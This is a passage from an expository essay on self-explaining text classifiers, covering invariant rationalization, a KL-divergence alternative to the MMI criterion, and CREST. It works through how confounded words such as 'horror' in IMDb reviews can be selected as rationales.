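Another approach builds the explanation into the classifier. In the systems of this kind that Jacovi and Goldberg criticized, a selector picks a rationale from the text, and a predictor sees only that rationale. Training rewards the pair for correct labels and penalizes rationales that are too long or too scattered. This amounts to choosing the words $Z$ that have the most mutual information with the label $Y$, meaning those that remove the most uncertainty about it.

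*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains why a selector trained to pick predictive text can pick confounded words. It uses beer reviews in which each writer scored smell, taste and other aspects separately. To explain the smell score, the selector should pick the passage about smell. But beers that smell good also tend to taste good and get a good overall verdict. In the paper's numerical example, the passages about smell, taste and the overall verdict each predict the smell score correctly 90% of the time, so selecting by accuracy doesn't favor the passage about smell.

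In an IMDb review, clear praise predicts the label better than "horror" does, so a selector would usually pick the praise. It is more likely to pick "horror" when the review expresses only faint opinions, which is when a reader most needs to know what the classifier used.

Chang and colleagues propose using data from several environments, such as different brands of beer. In their example, 50% of beers smell good in one environment and 60% in another. The sentence about smell predicts the score correctly 90% of the time in both. In the second environment, the overall verdict is right 92.6% of the time when favorable and 86.7% when unfavorable, and the sentence about taste is right 91.2% and 88.3% of the time. These shifts show which passages only accompany the score.

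To exploit this, they train two predictors. Both see the rationale, but only one knows which environment the review comes from. If $L$ is the prediction error of the first and $L_e$ that of the second, the selector minimizes

$$L+\lambda\,h(L-L_e)$$

where $h$ is an increasing function and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If knowing the environment improves the prediction, the rationale's relation to the label must differ between environments, and the selector pays for it.

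For "horror", the environments could be the worked example and the collection of acclaimed horror films. A review with the word has a 61% chance of being negative in the first and 20% in the second, so the penalty would discourage selecting the word. But the penalty would also discourage selecting genuine praise. A review with the strong word of praise has a 14% chance of being negative in the first environment and 4% in the second, because negative reviews are rarer there.

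The method assumes that the evidence determines the label in the same way in every environment, but IMDb reviewers reach a verdict before they choose their words. Balancing the labels within each environment solves this problem. After balancing, a review containing the word of praise has a 14% chance of being negative in both environments, while a review containing "horror" has a 61% chance in one and a 50% chance in the other. The method still requires someone to find environments in which the link between genre and verdict differs.

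### Looking at the text that remains

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) argues that such penalties are hard to tune. If the penalty is weak, a confounded word still scores better than an irrelevant one, so training can get stuck on it, while a strong penalty outweighs the difference between irrelevant words and real evidence. Splitting the data into environments also requires knowing a lot about the confounders beforehand.

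They judge a rationale by what happens when it is missing. Let $X$ be the whole review and $X_{-Z}$ the review without the selected words. The selector maximizes

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid X_{-Z})\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the genuine evidence accounts for the label completely, removing a confounded word changes nothing, just like removing an irrelevant one.

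On IMDb the evidence doesn't completely account for the label, but the criterion still works fairly well in the worked example. A review with "horror" and the strong word of praise has a 21% chance of being negative. Removing "horror" lowers the chance to 14%, a divergence of about 0.02, while removing the praise raises it to 61%, a divergence of 0.34. The criterion therefore favors the praise much more strongly. If the review praises the film in several places, the selector has to remove all of them to change the prediction much, so a strict limit on length could weaken the signal.

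On six datasets, Liu and colleagues report that their method improved the overlap with human rationales by up to 10.4% over several recent alternatives.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection still applies, because a selector can signal the label through its choice of words, even if those words don't predict the label in the dataset. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023), an earlier paper in this line of work, addresses such signals together with ordinary confounding. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns in its subtitle of spurious correlations "in even clean datasets".

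*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) combines rationales with revisions. One model selects the important words, and a language model replaces them to reverse the verdict. A second selector then trains on both versions, with a penalty unless it picks the replaced words in the original and their replacements in the revision. The second selector could still learn to pick "horror" if the first model selects it, because the language model might then replace the genre along with the opinion.

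Accuracy on IMDb hardly changed, at 91.2% compared with 91.1% for the same kind of classifier without revisions. It rose from 91.4% to 92.9% on human revisions and from 86.0% to 86.8% on Amazon reviews. Agreement with human rationales for film reviews, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.673 to 0.690. Results varied by about 0.02 between training runs, so that last improvement may be due to chance.
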